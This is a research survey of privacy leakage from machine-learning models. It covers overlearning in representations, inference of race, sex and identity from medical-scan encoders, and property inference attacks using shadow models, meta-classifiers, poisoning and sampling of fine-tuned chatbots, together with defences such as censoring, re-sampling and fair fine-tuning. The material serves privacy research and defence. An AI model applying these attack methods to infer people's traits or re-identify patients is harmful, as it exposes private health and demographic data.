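The benefit for tweets shrank as the new dataset grew, from 13 points at the smallest size to 7 at the largest, as we would expect if the old layers mainly make up for a shortage of labelled data. But reuse can help even without a shortage. Yosinski and colleagues found an average gain of 1.6 points on hundreds of thousands of photos when they let the copied layers keep learning.

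In two of the seven cases, the photos of places and the Flickr photos, the original model started from layers already trained on ImageNet. The places model's ability to tell a kitchen from a bedroom may come more from ImageNet than from learning to tell indoors from outdoors. Developers often start from a general model, and training it on a narrow task does not necessarily remove the features that model already has.

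### What censoring cost

Song and Shmatikov also tried to train networks whose representations don't reveal the trait, which they call censoring. In adversarial censoring, a second network learns to predict the trait from the representation, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail while keeping the intended one accurate. Information-theoretic censoring penalizes the representation for containing information about the trait and, separately, for keeping any detail of the input. Each cell below gives accuracy on the intended task, then the probe's accuracy on the trait, in percent.

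| Task / trait | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality index / age | 84.3 / 32.5 | 80.2 / 32.0 | 82.6 / 26.6 |
| Gender / race | 90.4 / 62.2 | 90.2 / 53.3 | 88.2 / 53.3 |
| Gender / identity | 98.8 / 33.7 | 97.9 / 30.2 | 97.7 / 10.6 |
| Indoors or outdoors / scene | 91.4 / 31.0 | 90.8 / 12.6 | 89.8 / 2.3 |
| Author's age / author | 76.2 / 38.5 | 58.0 / 34.3 | no result |
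| Review score / author | 57.8 / 33.1 | 56.8 / 27.3 | no result |
| Identity / same photo | 77.3 / 88.0 | 52.0 / 70.0 | 29.6 / 82.0 |

Adversarial censoring lowered the accuracy of the age model for tweets by 18 points and barely protected the people who wrote them. Information-theoretic censoring lowered the indoor-outdoor model's accuracy by less than 2 points and brought the probe's accuracy close to the 1.4% achieved by always guessing the most common class. But an attacker with labelled data could still recover part of the censored information.

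Censoring only the top layer also leaves the lower layers available for reuse, so Song and Shmatikov censored each layer of the FaceScrub gender classifier in turn. A moderate setting on the first layer lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and removed nearly all the benefit of repurposing the model. The strongest setting on the same layer lowered accuracy by 45 points, which left the model no better than always guessing the more common gender.

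Song and Shmatikov (2020) conclude that overlearning may be "intrinsic" to some tasks, because there may be no features that reveal a person's gender but not their race. They tested only two methods of removing unwanted traits from representations, which is thin evidence for such a broad claim. Stadler and colleagues object that the claim rests on too few tasks, traits and techniques, though they also prove that, under realistic conditions, a useful representation must leak something beyond the label it was trained to predict. More recent methods do better on particular traits. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of job biographies, leaving three kinds of probe within 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points of the accuracy achieved by always guessing the majority gender. The person's profession could still be predicted from the representations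 with about 73% to 75% accuracy.

### What later studies changed

The best-known result, that a gender classifier reveals race, does not hold for every network. *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (2021) repeated the test on UTKFace with ResNet-18, a larger standard design. The probe was right about race 42.2% of the time, while always guessing the most common race would have been right 42.1% of the time. The study also trained ResNet-18 by contrastive learning, in which a network first learns, without labels, to match altered copies of the same photo. A probe on that network was right 70.1% of the time. The two networks predicted gender almost equally well, at 87.5% and 85.8%, so accuracy on the intended task is a poor guide to what a representation reveals.

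ResNet-18 did overlearn in the opposite direction. *ML-Doctor* (2021) trained it to classify race in the same face dataset, and a probe predicted gender with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Distinguishing four races may require more varied features than distinguishing two genders, but neither study tested this.

Training can also remove information by pulling the representations of all examples in a class close together. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that the training methods that separated ImageNet classes most cleanly also produced representations less useful for other tasks. If every photo of a woman ended up with the same representation, a probe could recover only that the photo showed a woman. Ordinary training doesn't seem to go nearly that far. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness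 of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for such a collapse on two image and two text datasets and found no strong evidence of it.

Later work supports the claim that overlearning doesn't depend on a correlation in the training data. *CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to recognise blond hair on photos balanced so that hair colour was uncorrelated with a second, private trait. A probe still predicted that trait correctly 87.6% of the time. This network had also started from ImageNet weights, so the hair-colour task may not have made the trait detectable. Retraining the network to hide the trait and removing parts of the network lowered the probe's accuracy to 62.7%, while hair-colour recognition fell by 1.5 points.

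A model does not necessarily use a trait that can be read from its internal representations. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a sensitive trait was about equally easy to read from models trained on balanced and unbalanced data, but the model trained on balanced data relied on it much less. Overlearning alone is therefore not evidence that a model discriminates.

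The probes in ML-Doctor were reading general features of faces, which the model computes for anyone's photo, so overlearning is not mainly a matter of memorising training examples. ML-Doctor found no clear relationship between how badly a model had overfitted and how much a probe could read from it. Training with differential privacy reduced membership inference to roughly chance accuracy in most of the paper's tests, but lowered the probes' accuracy by only 1 to 7 points.

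Recent studies, some of them very small, have found similar leaks in other kinds of data. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested four audio encoders that developers use to detect sounds such as alarms and breaking glass. A probe trained on one two-second clip of each speaker could tell which of five people was talking between 43% and 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Five speakers are too few to show how well this would work in a large population.

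### How much an attacker needs

Song and Shmatikov's face classifiers were small, with photos of only 50 by 50 pixels, and their attacker had half as many labelled examples as the developer, which an outsider rarely would. AI agents may make labelled examples easier to get. Song, Wang and Martin (2026), in *PersonaFingerprint*, used agents to imitate people with 15 browsing styles and recorded their encrypted web traffic. They then probed a network they had trained only to identify which website someone was visiting. On several sites, the probe identified the browsing style 20 to 30 points more accurately than one given random features. The experiment doesn't show that the probe would work on real people.

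An attacker may not need labelled examples to infer traits from a text's representation. *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that computes a representation of each candidate trait's name and picks the trait whose representation is closest to the text's. The attack requires a general language model because the model must represent both the text and the trait names, which a narrow image classifier cannot do.

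In many of these experiments, the trait is also visible in the input. Anyone with a clear photo of a face can usually guess the person's gender, and often their race, without a probe. The representation therefore matters most when it reaches someone who doesn't have the photo, or when people can't see the trait in the input, which is a particular concern with medical scans.

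## What has been measured in medical scans and other body data?

Hospitals record patients' age, sex and often race alongside their scans, so researchers can check how much a medical model reveals about patients. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a scan contains information about a trait, meaning that a network trained to predict the trait from the scan can do so. The second is that a model trained for a different task, such as detecting disease, retains that information in its representations. The third is that the model uses the information to make its own prediction. A disease model might not retain all the information in a scan, or use all that it retains.

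### Age, sex and race in the image

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye (the retina) from 284,335 patients. The photos came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. On 12,026 other UK Biobank participants, the networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97. Their age predictions were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. Results for 999 other EyePACS patients were similar.

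Some traits were much harder to predict. The AUROC for current smoking was 0.71, and predictions of body mass index were barely better than guessing the average. The team also built smaller networks that highlight the parts of a photo they rely on, and asked ophthalmologists to review the highlighted areas without telling them which trait was being predicted. The networks highlighted blood vessels when predicting age and mainly the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, when predicting sex.

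Poplin and colleagues trained their networks to predict these traits, so the study shows only that retinal photos contain information about them. A model trained to detect eye disease might not retain that information.

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, did the same for patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't normally tell from a scan. A journal published the study as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The team trained a network on each of three US collections of chest X-rays, which together covered about 244,000 patients. The networks identified Asian, Black and White patients with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99. The AUROC was still between 0.89 and 0.98 when each network was tested on the other two collections, so the networks were not just using patterns specific to one hospital.

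Networks trained on other kinds of scan could also predict race. For chest CT, the AUROC was 0.96 on patients from the same collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on patients from two others. For neck X-rays, it was 0.92. The paper's tables give different figures for mammograms (0.84 or 0.91) and hand X-rays (0.87 or 0.91). All these figures are far above chance.

### The search for a simple explanation

Banerjee and colleagues tested several features that differ on average between racial groups and might have revealed a patient's race. In some tests they predicted race from one feature alone, and in others they removed the feature from the images. The AUROC is for identifying Black patients, White patients or each group in turn, depending on the test.

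| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.96–0.99 |
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| Breast density only | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| X-rays of patients with no recorded disease | 0.93–0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as dense bone, flattened | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with one of nine squares blanked out | 0.90–0.91 |
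| One of the nine squares only | 0.60–0.88 |

Networks could also predict race from degraded X-rays. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 when the team shrank the images to 160 by 160 pixels, and it was still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels, which can show little more than where the picture is light or dark. The team also filtered out everything except fine texture. Networks trained on these images still predicted race well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays.

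These tests show that body size, disease or one part of the image can't be the whole explanation. But most of them examine a single feature, and the team acknowledges that many weak clues might add up to a strong one. The team never found out what the networks were detecting, so they doubt that developers could remove race from medical images without also ruining them for diagnosis.

### What disease models retain

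In a smaller test, the most relevant one for narrow models, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced only its last layer with a new one that predicts race. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. Predicting race from diagnoses alone had given at most 0.61, so the correlation between race and disease explains little of this result.

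A network trained to predict race did much better on the same collection, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Anyone who has the X-ray and enough labelled examples would therefore predict race better by training their own classifier. Banerjee and colleagues did not report the same test on an untrained network for comparison.

Later studies found the same pattern more widely. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) covers models trained to detect four chest conditions, an eye disease and skin disease. Researchers froze each model and trained a new last layer to predict patients' age, sex and race. The models' representations contained significant information about all three across tasks and types of image.

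General-purpose medical models may make such traits more prominent than narrower models do. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) compares a foundation model, which is trained on a large collection of images for later use in many tasks, with a model trained on CheXpert, one of the three X-ray collections. The authors plotted the main variations in each model's representations of 42,884 patients. Men and women separated clearly in the foundation model but not in the CheXpert model, and racial groups also differed more in the foundation model. However, such plots can miss a trait that a probe would find.

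*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a frozen foundation model outperformed three radiologists at judging the sex, age and race of patients in 480 X-rays. Each radiologist had over ten years' experience of chest imaging. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task.

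### Whether a model uses what it retains

Banerjee and colleagues warned that disease models are likely to use race in their decisions. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the original last layer may not use the information that the new one uses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that it is unclear how to establish whether a model uses a trait it has encoded.

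*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes one way to test whether a model relies on a trait such as age. Researchers measure how well a probe can predict the trait from the model and how unequally the model performs across groups, then check whether the two measures are correlated. If models that retain more information about age also perform less equally across age groups, they are probably relying on age. If unequal performance doesn't change with the amount retained, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as a shortage of training images from one group.

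Whether a model uses a trait matters much more for discrimination than for privacy, because someone who steals the model's representations can infer patients' race from them even if the model doesn't use race in its diagnoses.

### Matching scans of the same patient

Scans can also show whether two records belong to the same person. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient. Its AUROC was 0.994 on a public collection of 30,805 patients. This is a strong result for comparing two X-rays, but finding one patient in an archive is harder. If the network wrongly matched 1% of other patients, a search through 30,000 patients would return about 300 wrong ones.

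Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) tested searches of this kind in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval in large ophthalmic databases*. To help hospitals find misfiled images, they trained an encoder on 227,004 retinal photos from a Dutch study that had followed some people for over 30 years. Given a new photo and earlier photos of thousands of eyes, the encoder ranked the correct eye first 99.7% of the time. On British and American collections not used in training, the rates were 97.2% and 97.6%.

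This encoder was extremely good at recognising eyes, but its representations revealed little about some other traits. A probe for sex had an AUROC of 0.70, far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reached with networks trained to predict sex. The probe was a simple classifier trained on about 4,000 eyes, so a more powerful one might have found more. The AUROC for ethnicity was 0.93, but about 97% of participants were European, so that figure depends on a small number of people.

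Both teams trained their networks to match patients. Nebbia and colleagues asked in 2025 whether models trained for other purposes would also allow matching. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* that Nebbia's team could retrieve a patient's other images using representations from frozen medical foundation models. This worked for retinal photos, chest X-rays and OCT, a type of scan that shows the layers of the retina. According to Vargas Quiros and colleagues, a model that Nebbia's team adapted specifically for retrieval returned a correct first result for retinal photos 82.3% of the time. That test seems to have covered only about 180 patients, with around 22 images each.

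Engelmann and colleagues replied in 2026 that near-identical images explained the apparent re-identification. If a clinic photographs the same eye twice in one visit, the two photos have the same lighting, framing and camera settings. A model can match them without recognising anything distinctive about the eye. An attacker trying to link records from two hospitals would have no such pairs.

Vargas Quiros and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their main tests, which barely changed the results. Eyes are therefore distinctive enough to match across visits. But their encoder had learned to match eyes, so its success doesn't show that a general medical model can match them.

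Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Eye-dentity*, tested frozen foundation models on OCT scans. With the best models, a small classifier trained to compare scans ranked the right person first 78% of the time on high-resolution scans. When the scans came from different devices, matching was near chance. Either the models were partly detecting the device, or they represented the same eye differently when the device changed. In both cases, an attacker whose reference scans came from a different device would have gained little.

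### Five encoders and two sets of brain scans

Bajar and colleagues studied brain MRI scans from separate visits. They imagined a hospital that releases representations of its scans instead of the scans. The attacker has the public encoder that produced the representations and a separate collection of brain scans, but not the hospital's originals.

The team tested five encoders without further training. Three had learned general features from brain MRI, and one of these, AnatCL, had also used anatomical measurements and patients' ages as a guide. DINO-ViT had learned from ordinary photographs, and SAM-Med3D had learned to outline organs and other structures in medical scans. SAM-Med3D is the closest of the five to a narrow model, but none was trained to identify patients.

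The scans came from two datasets of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The developers had not used either dataset to train the encoders. OASIS-2 has 150 people, scanned two to five times at intervals of at least a year. MIRIAD has 69 people, most of them scanned more often, at intervals of two weeks to two years. The team removed 185 MIRIAD scans that repeated another scan from the same session.

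For the matching test, the team compared each scan's representation, a list of numbers, with that of every other scan in the same collection. They calculated the distance between two scans by adding up the relative differences between their lists, and counted a success when the closest scan belonged to the same person. To infer recorded sex, they trained a classifier on some people's representations and tested it on other people's. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for women and men. All figures in the table are percentages.

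| Representation | Match, OASIS-2 | Match, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1 | 99.4 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4 | 97.5 | 78.9 | 87.2 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5 | 97.1 | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6 | 97.3 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9 | 77.5 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| 15 anatomical measurements | 75.0 | 99.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Chance | 0.7 | 1.5 | 50 | 50 |

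The encoders rank in nearly opposite orders on the two risks. AnatCL was the best at matching patients and the worst at revealing their sex, while SAM-Med3D was the worst at matching but the second best at revealing sex. A hospital that chose an encoder because it made patients hard to match could therefore end up exposing their sex.

The comparison can't isolate the cause of these differences because the encoders vary in design, training data and scan preparation. AnatCL, for instance, works from maps of the brain's grey matter, which already emphasize individual anatomy. Matching patients using only the three types of anatomical measurement that guided AnatCL's training worked almost as well as using its full representation.

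The 15 measurements in the table, such as the volumes or thicknesses that standard brain-imaging software can compute, matched patients better than three of the five encoders on OASIS-2 and better than all five on MIRIAD. They show how distinctive a brain is even without a learned representation, but an attacker in this scenario couldn't use them because computing them requires the original scan. The encoders' results show how much of the scan's identifying information remains in the released numbers.

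Matching rates are higher on MIRIAD partly because it has more scans of each person. When the team kept only two to five scans per person, the rate for SAM-Med3D fell from 77.5% to 59.1%, but the rates for the other four models stayed above 90%. MIRIAD also has fewer people to confuse with one another and shorter gaps between scans.

The team also calculated a linkability score, which doesn't depend directly on the number of people in the collection. It considers every pair of scans from the same person and asks how strongly their similarity *s* suggests a match:

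linkability = average over true pairs of max(0, 2 × Pr(same person | *s*) − 1).

A pair of scans adds zero to the score if, given their similarity, a match is no more likely than not, and one if a match is certain. AnatCL scored 0.93 on OASIS-2 and 0.97 on MIRIAD, while SAM-Med3D scored 0.26 and 0.51. A hospital can calculate the score before releasing anything because it knows which scans belong to the same patient. The score depends on how common true pairs are assumed to be.

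The matching test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Every scan had at least one true match in the collection, whereas a real attacker may have no other scan of the patient. The attacker's reference scans also came from the same collection as the target, whereas the attack scenario involves a patient who visits two different clinics. The OCT results suggest that a change of equipment could greatly affect matching.

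The sex results need to be compared with how well head size alone predicts sex, since men's heads are larger on average, but the study doesn't test this. MIRIAD is also so small that a few people could noticeably change its figures. Even so, Brain-MRI-SSL's representations predicted sex with over 90% balanced accuracy on both collections, which shows that replacing scans with representations does not make patients anonymous.

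### What the attacker must already have

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a leak by both what the attacker must already know and what the model reveals. The paper presents no experiments, but its approach helps to compare the leaks described above. To match a brain scan, an attacker needs another scan of the same person, and that scan must have a name attached if the attacker is to re-identify the patient. To infer sex, the attacker needs only labelled scans of strangers.

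The difference matters because few outsiders have a collection of named medical scans. For this reason, Vargas Quiros and colleagues consider malicious use of their retinal encoder highly unlikely. They will still give it only to verified users under a licence, because they fear that public release could lead policymakers to limit the sharing of eye images, which might slow research. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* describes a 2026 commentary in which Santos and colleagues express "cautious optimism" about foundation models, because several factors limit re-identification in practice and developers can add safeguards.

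Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a membership inference scenario in which a researcher has a tissue slide from a known patient and access to a model trained on breast cancer cases. The model represents the slide in a way typical of its training images, which suggests that the patient was in the cancer group. The frequency of such leaks is unknown, and they note that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get the same information.

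## Can a model reveal facts about the group it was trained on?

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a statistic about everyone in the training data, such as the share of women or of people with HIV. The attacker doesn't need data about any particular patient, as they would to match or profile a patient from a scan.

*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines a distribution inference attack as a game. The attacker picks two possible populations, for example one with 40% women and one with 60%. A trainer flips a coin to choose between them, draws a training set from the chosen population and trains a model on it. The attacker then gets access to the model and has to say which population the training data came from, which blind guessing would get right half the time.

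### A classifier that reads other models

Ateniese and colleagues introduced the attack in 2015. The attacker trains shadow models on each population, then trains a meta-classifier to tell those models apart. The meta-classifier takes a list of each model's parameters as input, rather than its outputs. The team was able to infer the accents of the people whose voices were used to train a speech-recognition system.

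Neural networks made this harder. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the network's list of parameters without changing its predictions, and a layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. In 2018 Ganju and colleagues designed a meta-classifier that applies the same function to every neuron in a layer and adds up the results, so the order no longer matters. They trained it on 800 shadow models per population. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) cites one use of the meta-classifier. If an organisation had trained a model to detect cryptocurrency mining on its computers, an attacker could use it to try to learn from that model whether the computers had the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

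Both of these attacks need the model's weights, but *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) showed that an attacker can succeed with queries alone. The attacker sends the same set of up to 1,000 records to each of 100 shadow models and trains the meta-classifier on the models' confidence scores.

In one example, two hospitals pool their records to train a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in hospital. Encryption prevents either hospital from seeing the other's records. One hospital then uses the model to guess whether women make up a third or two thirds of the other's patients. In a test on real medical records, the guess was right 73% of the time, although sex had almost no correlation with the length of stay. Leaving sex out of the training data lowered this only to 69%, because other fields in the records are correlated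 with sex.

A real attacker would rarely know that only two answers are possible. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five possible shares of women, from 10% to 90%, on census data without a field for sex. The attack picked the correct share between 44% and 59% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Some early success rates were probably too high. Suri and Evans reproduced the accuracy earlier teams had reported, but it fell significantly once they ensured that the attacker and the trainer shared no records and that all training sets were the same size. Without these precautions, a meta-classifier may detect some other difference between the two sets of models.

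### Counting an attack in records

An attacker's success rate also depends on how much the two populations differ, since proportions of 20% and 90% are much easier to tell apart than 40% and 60%. Suri and Evans therefore estimate how many records an attacker would have to draw at random from the training population to tell the two apart equally well.

Suppose that either 40% or 60% of the patients are women. An attacker who sees the sex of one random patient, and guesses accordingly, is right 60% of the time. With three patients, the attacker goes by the majority, which is right with probability

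0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If an attack on the model is right 65% of the time, it therefore leaks about three records' worth of information, in this case the sex of three anonymous patients, which few hospitals would worry about.

Suri and Evans don't count records directly in this way. For an attack with accuracy ω and two possible shares α₀ < α₁, they use the formula

*n* = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(α₀/α₁, (1 − α₁)/(1 − α₀))).

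In the example, the formula gives 0.23 records instead of three. It is based on an upper limit on how accurate anyone could be with *n* records, so it gives only a minimum, and the true number can be far higher. For an attack that distinguishes 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy, the reported figure is 42 records, but an attacker counting directly would need about 6,800.

The measure is more reliable when the attacker estimates the share itself. It then equals α(1 − α) divided by the squared error of the estimate, the same formula that relates a random sample's size to its error. On a model that predicts income from census data, the attack estimated the share of women about as well as nine random records would, which is a typical error of 17 percentage points if half the people are women. On a model that judges age from hand X-rays, the attack did as well as 269 records, an error of about 3 points.

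### A stronger attack through queries

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that needs no meta-classifier. The attacker trains 50 shadow models on each population and sends the same inputs to all of them and to the target model. The attack then pairs shadow models from the two populations and checks which model in each pair has confidence scores closer to the target's, as measured by KL divergence. It chooses the population whose models are closer in the majority of pairs.

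The table shows how often three attacks distinguished a training set in which 50% of the records have the trait from one in which 20% do. The first attack uses only the model's accuracy on test data, the second applies Ganju and colleagues' method to the model's weights, and the third is the new attack.

| Model's task / trait | Accuracy only | Weights | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: income / women | 50.0% | 78.6% | 89.8% |
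| Texas hospitals: procedure / women | 50.0% | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| Celebrity photos: smiling / women | 54.4% | 57.6% | 89.6% |
| Celebrity photos: mouth open / wavy hair | 52.0% | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| Celebrity photos: mouth open / high cheekbones | 50.0% | 95.8% | 84.6% |
| Hand X-rays: age / women | 90.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Anyone who has the weights can also run the model and collect its confidence scores. So where the second attack does worse than the third, its meta-classifier must be failing to use some of the information in the weights.

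Wavy hair has essentially no correlation with an open mouth, and the model's confidence scores reveal little about what share of people in the training data had wavy hair. But the model's weights reveal that share with 92% accuracy. The weights evidently depend on the trait, although Suri and colleagues suggest that training would not make a model use an unrelated trait. Similarly, Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers retained information about race.

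The formula gives a value of 2.1 records for the attack on the census model, which was 89.8% accurate, but it takes about 15 random records to distinguish 50% from 20% with that accuracy. Suri and colleagues sometimes take a figure below one to mean that an attack reveals less than a single record would, which understates the leak. Even 15 records give only a rough idea of a group and are too few to distinguish 50% from 45%.

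The attack also works under less favourable conditions. On the census model, its accuracy averaged 82.5% over a range of shares. With only five shadow models per population it was 73.0%, and with labels instead of confidence scores it was 77.3%. It fell to 56.6% when the attacker's shadow models were of a much simpler type than the target. In all these tests, the attacker had plenty of data from the same source as the target's training data, which Suri and colleagues admit is often unlikely in practice.

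### Why models leak group statistics

Hartmann and colleagues trace the leak to three causes. The first is that the relationship the model is supposed to learn differs between the two populations. For example, an online shop might train a model to predict who will buy a surfboard, using the month as an input. The customers probably live in the northern hemisphere if June raises the prediction and in the southern hemisphere if June lowers it.

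This may also explain why the hand X-ray model leaked so much. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the best guess at a child's age from an X-ray depends on the share of girls in the training data.

A model can also leak information about its training group because its developers made a wrong assumption about the data. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = *x* + 1 in two populations, but the developers fit a line that has to pass through zero. If *x* is always close to 1 in the training data, the slope will be close to 2. If *x* is always close to 10, the slope will be close to 1.1. Anyone who sees the slope can tell which range the data came from, and collecting more data from the same population doesn't prevent this.

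The last cause is the limited size of the training set. Even a correctly chosen model deviates a little from the true relationship, and the typical size of the deviation depends on how varied the data are. This leak shrinks as the training set grows.

Better modelling fixes the wrong assumption, and more data reduces the random error. But when the relationship between the features and the outcome differs between groups, a more accurate model leaks more about the group it was trained on, so developers can't remove this leak without making the model worse at its task. Hartmann and colleagues propose training models to rely only on features that cause the outcome, on the theory that causes work the same way everywhere. They tested this on synthetic data.

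Suri and colleagues' results fit this account. Models that were better at their tasks generally leaked more about their training group, and much of this leakage appeared after a single pass through the training data. The leakage declined when a model began to overfit, even though overfitting makes membership inference easier.

### What defenders can do

Differential privacy does little to hide group statistics, because noise added to individual records largely cancels out over a whole dataset, as Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) explain in *QuanText*. Suri and colleagues found that training the census model with an ε of 1 cut the attack's average accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%, but accuracy rose to 86.4% when the attacker trained the shadow models with the same noise. The noise had mainly made the target model look different from the shadow models, and organisations often publish the settings an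 attacker would need to copy.

Re-sampling works much better. An owner with records of 7,000 women and 3,000 men can discard 4,000 of the women at random and train on the balanced remainder. In Suri and colleagues' tests, this reduced the attack's average accuracy to below 54% for one model trained on celebrity photos, below 57% for the census model and about 60% for an X-ray model on which the attack had been almost perfectly accurate. The owner must know in advance which statistic to hide and be able to spare the data. Re-sampling can also change how well the model works for different groups. On the X-rays, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) rose for some groups and fell for others, by as much as 20%.

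*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) proposes using a fairness method as a defence. The owner first trains a model on one group, such as men, and then trains it further on another, such as women, mixing in a sample of the first group's records so that the model doesn't forget them. The second stage penalises the model for violating equalised odds, which requires that people with the same true outcome be equally likely to get a positive prediction whatever their group.

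On Californian census data, a model trained only on men was 14.3 percentage points more accurate for one sex than for the other, a gap that would reveal which group it was trained on. Fair fine-tuning reduced this gap to 2.5 points, and reduced the gap for race from 15.3 points to 3.7. Most of this protection may come from adding the missing group, since the same procedure without the fairness penalty reduced the gap for sex to 4.2 points.

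Naidu also proves a limit on the leak:

leak ≤ Δ × *W*,

where Δ is the model's largest violation of equalised odds and *W*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the make-up of the two populations differs. The proof, however, concerns how often one finished model gives positive predictions in each population. In Suri and Evans's game, the attacker has to work out which population produced the model. Two models could each treat men and women equally and still differ from each other in ways that shadow models would detect.

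The experiments don't settle this, because Naidu tested the defence only against an attacker who compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. When the training data contained even 10% women, the accuracy gap was at most 1.6 points without any defence. That attacker would learn almost nothing in such cases, but one who uses confidence scores might learn more.

Owners who publish text instead of a model can alter the text first. Wang and colleagues' method picks at random from several plausible mixes of traits close to the real one, then has a language model rewrite the records to match. It changes related traits as well as the secret one, because an attacker could otherwise use them to infer the secret. Under idealised conditions, the protection would also cover any model later trained on the text.

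### Poisoned training data

Some attackers can poison the training data, meaning they contribute records chosen to make the finished model depend more strongly on the statistic they want to learn. Suri and colleagues describe such attacks as highly effective. One version, by Mahloujifar and colleagues, needs only the model's predicted labels, though it works less well on more complex models. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, note that poisoning can also reveal whether a group appears in the data at all.

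In pooled training, every partner supplies records and so has a chance to poison the model. Even a partner who contributes honestly can learn something about the others' data. Zhang and colleagues found that the last partner to join is the most exposed, because the others can compare the models from before and after that partner joined.

### Chatbots trained on patients' conversations

A classifier returns only labels and scores, but a language model writes text that resembles its training data. An attacker can therefore ask it for many imitation records and count how many have a given trait. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this on three open language models. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on conversations between patients and doctors. Each training set had 6,500 conversations, and women made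 up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients.

The attacker gives the model three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and has it continue each one 2,000 times. Another language model then labels each imaginary patient as a man or a woman. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on whole conversations, the estimated share of women in the training data was off by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average. By Suri and Evans's measure, that estimate is about as accurate as one based on roughly a thousand real conversations.

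The result depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. When Llama 3 was trained to produce only the doctor's replies, the average errors were between 6 and 24 points, because this training did much less to teach it how patients describe themselves. An attacker with similar conversations could narrow that range to between 7 and 11 points by training shadow models and comparing how often the models used words such as "ovaries".

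The attack could also estimate how common some diagnoses were. Mental disorders came up in 5.1% of a larger set of conversations, and the fine-tuned Llama 3's estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 before fine-tuning. For childbirth, which came up in 10.6%, the fine-tuned model's estimate was off by 4.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the original model less likely to write about the subject.

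Researchers have also tried changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, so that its text no longer reflects the true proportions in its training data. This may fail if the attacker knows the normal setting or has the model's weights. A follow-up paper, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), proposes alignment, the training that shapes how a chatbot behaves, as a defence.

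### Does a group statistic harm anyone?

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because an attacker learns something general about the training data and can hardly deduce anything private about a particular person from it. The paper's examples, such as inferring whether a classifier's training images contained noise, are harmless to individuals.

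Domingo-Ferrer allows one exception. In some systems, many phones train a model together without sharing their data. If one phone holds only its owner's health measurements, a property of that phone's dataset is a fact about the owner.

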